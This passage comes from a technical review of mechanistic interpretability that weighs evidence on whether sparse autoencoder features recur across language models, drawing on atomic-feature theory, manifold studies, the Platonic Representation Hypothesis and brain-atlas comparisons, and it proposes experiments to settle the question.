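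Independence is hard to establish because most hosts in these studies are transformers trained on overlapping web text. Two such models may both have a feature for a phrase in cookie notices because the phrase appeared many times in the training data of both. They would have learned the same feature, but this would be little evidence that a network trained on other text would learn it too. Bangachev and colleagues examined 435 pairs of representations to find properties that predict how well two models align. Pairs aligned better when both models were text models, when both had plenty of training data, and when both were recent. The researchers think newer models are closer to a common truth, but newer models may also resemble each other because their developers use similar data and methods.

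The fifth premise fails if registration works mainly for common features. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and text-embedding models arrange English words, in groups of 500 from common to rare. Agreement about which words are neighbours decreased roughly linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ increased, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The trend remained when they used only words that every model encodes as a single token, or only words from one part of speech.

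Sampling error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the researchers attribute the decline to noise. They think the models learned the same thing, but less precisely for rare words. If they are right, a rare feature without a match may still be shared, but a registration that succeeds only on common features cannot show that it is. Lan and colleagues, for instance, kept only about a fifth of their pairs.

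### The case for fixed features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model's activations are built from one true list of features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is

$$f(x)=A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the $M$ atomic directions and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, of which at most $K$ are above zero.

Their uniqueness theorem compares this atomic dictionary with any other that describes the same activations exactly. No other such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ active features per input, and one with fewer entries must use at least $2K$ features on some input. A dictionary that matches the atomic one in both number of entries and active features per input can differ from it only in the order of its entries.

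They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" then give a shorter description.

The theorem requires that small groups of directions don't come close to cancelling one another out, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with richly varied strengths. In the weather example, hot and cold cancel and no day is both, so both conditions fail and two equally compact dictionaries can describe the data. No finite collection of text literally satisfies the second condition, and real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. The theorem shows that sparsity can force a unique answer, but whether it does in a real model has to be tested.

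The recovery principle applies even to dictionaries that have too few features and are only approximately optimal. An atom is sure to appear in a dictionary of $m$ features if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the correct number of active features, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that for any two atoms, each is sometimes active without the other.

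The guarantee is weak. If the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, doubling the number of guaranteed atoms requires a dictionary four times as large. The theory therefore predicts that some features persist as dictionaries grow, but not how many.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. Their main results were:

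- Features persist as dictionaries grow. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 per cent of Gemini's directions and 69 per cent of Nemotron's had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When the researchers matched features by activity instead, the figures were 60 and 66 per cent.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them.
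- Broad features that split can return. The smallest Gemini dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had features of their own. With 131,072, one feature again covered at least 93 per cent of each group.

The PCA comparison shows that similarity between the text collections can't by itself explain the overlap. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions can rotate freely wherever the data vary about equally in several directions. The researchers also report a simpler explanation for the return of the "a" feature. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the feature no longer disappeared at medium sizes, so the splitting probably came from a sparsity limit that was too tight.

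None of these three tests compares one model with another, so they bear on whether each model has fixed features, not on whether different models share them. Peng and colleagues tested for shared features in a smaller experiment, matching Gemini and Nemotron features by their activity. Each model's dictionary had 131,072 features. They found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7 (8 per cent of each dictionary) and 27,000 with at least 0.5 (21 per cent).

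These figures are lower bounds, and they include features that are never active. Some pairs below the strict threshold also look like correct matches. For example, both models have a feature for trigonometric half-angle identities, and the correlation between the two features is 0.58. The usual same-model baseline would show how many unmatched features are due to SAE variation. New text would also help, because Nemotron's developers had fine-tuned it on the datasets that supplied the 90 million texts.

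### The case for many valid descriptions

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs trained from different random seeds to the training loss, which has many local optima (dictionaries that no small change can improve). This fits their view of an SAE as one useful decomposition among many.

They also conclude that SAEs diverge as they get larger. This finding and the persistence that Peng and colleagues found can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. The persistent 73 per cent of Gemini's 4,096 features is about 2,970 features, only 2.3 per cent of a dictionary of 131,072. A stable core of common features can therefore coexist with a growing number of features that depend on the seed. The two sides disagree about these seed-dependent features, which on the atomic theory would also become stable in a large enough dictionary with the right sparsity.

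*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Concepts such as temperature, colour and date vary continuously, and the researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B represents them along curves and surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a ring. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses these shapes.

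An SAE can describe such a shape in two ways. A few features can span the space that contains it and be active together in varying proportions, as "hot" and "wet" are in the weather example. Or each feature can cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found an untidy mixture of the two in five SAE designs, with many more features than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade.

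Many sets of directions or tiles can describe the same shape, so SAEs with different random starts could learn different but equally valid features. The researchers suggest that this may explain unstable features. Their main experiments vary the SAE's design and sparsity rather than its seed, so they support the explanation only indirectly, but it fits the earlier evidence that GPT-2's unstable features occupy a reproducible subspace.

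Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce such shapes. They selected 12 month-related features from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each was active on all 366 dates. These strengths, without the decoder directions, reproduced much of the geometric structure of the original embeddings. But a set of tiles would do the same, so this result doesn't favour either account. Months also have names and fixed boundaries, which could lead any SAE to divide the year in the same places.

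Tiling can also make features look more reproducible than they are. Suppose a model represents the year as a ring, and two SAEs each divide it into 12 equal tiles with unrelated boundaries. Neighbouring directions within each dictionary are 30 degrees apart, so every direction in one is within 15 degrees of a direction in the other, a cosine of about 0.97 or higher. All 12 features would count as recurring, although the two SAEs divide the year differently. Comparing the dates on which the features are active would reveal the difference.

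### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the wider debate about universality is about overall geometry. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured how many pairs the two lists shared. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

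*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more candidates. The average overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car, but in a large one the image model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of candidates instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

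*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* had concluded instead that, after correction for chance, models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on distances. Koepke and colleagues object that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand inputs still measures broad categories. In reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to the query in a larger collection. That is true, but pairs of models of the same kind kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 after the same enlargement.

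Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues measured language models' strength with reasoning benchmarks and found that alignment with the image model levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues if the captions are informative enough. Both studies find much less agreement between image and text models than between models of the same kind.

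An atlas of language models needs agreement only between text models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long captions of photographs and compared how each model ranked the similarities between captions within a category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between model families. Some of this correlation may come from wording that the captions share, which could be tested by repeating the comparison on models with random weights. Still, the result is good evidence that language models have a similar overall geometry, at least for image captions. As the weather example shows, a similar geometry doesn't mean the models have the same features.

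Two studies connect geometry with features more directly. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on SAE codes instead of the original activations. The codes usually agreed more than the activations did, especially between image and text models, and most of the exceptions were pairs of models of the same kind. They propose that an input has the same features across models, but that models express each feature at different strengths. Inputs that share many features would then be neighbours in every model, although the distances would vary. However, the test used ten neighbours among 1,000 samples, so by the argument of Koepke and colleagues it measures broad agreement. It also compares neighbours rather than individual features.

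*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows why comparing neurons can understate the agreement between models. If a neuron in one model mixes three independent features equally, it correlates at only 0.58 with a neuron devoted to one of them, even if both models have all three features. A poor match between neurons is therefore weak evidence against shared features. In small artificial models with 64 known features and 16 or 32 neurons, matching SAE codes instead of neurons sharply raised the agreement between models trained from different seeds. With only eight neurons it lowered the agreement, possibly because the two models had kept different features. Matching SAE codes also raised agreement between image networks that differed only in their training seed.

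Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they had found the structure of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind that inference: all data come from one underlying space, that space is sparse, and the network and the SAE together reverse the process that produced the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that part of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks, which for features means testing their causal roles.

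### Eight atlases of one brain

Descriptions of the same brain can differ a lot. Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, used eight atlases to divide the left hemisphere of one scanned brain into regions. On average, a region in one atlas overlapped about five regions in another.

Names were a poor guide to which regions matched across brain atlases. Only 33 per cent of one atlas's "Superior Temporal" region lies in another atlas's "Superior Temporal Gyrus", while 36 per cent lies in that atlas's "Middle Temporal Gyrus". Two features with the same label could likewise activate on different inputs.

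The researchers also compared whole atlases with random divisions of the brain into the same number of regions. On a standard index, many pairs of atlases agreed no better than random divisions did. That index penalizes an atlas for subdividing another's regions, so they designed one that penalizes this less. On the new index, most pairs agreed better than random divisions did, but several still did not, particularly pairs that included a Talairach atlas. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in registering the atlases to the brain, which the researchers did not try to separate from differences in how the atlases define regions.

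Agreement was best for large structures deep in the brain, such as the thalamus and the putamen, which have clear edges, and usually worse in the cortex, where boundaries are more arbitrary. Features may follow the same pattern. Independent SAEs could agree on percent signs, which are either present or absent, but disagree on how to divide temperature or politeness. Each side of the debate over universality would then be right about different features.

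The two atlases that agreed best were both drawn by hand on this brain. Similar methods can produce similar maps, so agreement between SAEs of the same design is weaker evidence for natural boundaries than agreement between SAEs of different designs.

### Observations that would tell the positions apart

Existing results fit both positions because each allows for a stable core and an unstable remainder. The positions make different predictions about four experiments that researchers could run with current methods:

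| Experiment | If features are fixed | If many descriptions are equally valid |
|---|---|---|
| Train larger and larger dictionaries on one host, with several SAE seeds at each size | The number of features found in every run keeps growing | The number levels off, and most added features differ between runs |
| Add much more text about a rare subject and retrain | Features for that subject begin to recur | They still differ between runs |
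| Compare where features divide a continuous range, such as temperature | The divisions fall in the same places | The divisions move, although the features together cover the same range |
| Remove matched features from two hosts, one at a time and in groups | Single removals have the same effects | Only the removal of whole groups has the same effects |

Unless the dictionaries use a suitable sparsity setting, supporters of fixed features could blame any failure on too tight a limit. Peng and colleagues expect sparsity to matter but have no independent way to find the right value for a real model. Researchers should therefore test a range of values and decide in advance what result would count against the theory, because its supporters could otherwise always respond to an unstable dictionary by proposing a larger one.

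The second experiment separates noise from real ambiguity. If rare features fail to recur only because the SAEs were trained on too few examples, more examples should make them recur. If several sets of features describe the subject equally well, more examples would improve the reconstruction, but the runs would still disagree.

The first three experiments can show only whether features are fixed within one host. To test universality, researchers would have to repeat them on hosts with different designs and separate training text, using random-weight hosts as a control. If nearly every feature recurred across the SAEs for each host but few had counterparts in the other hosts, each host would have its own fixed features, and the claim that different networks learn the same features would be false.
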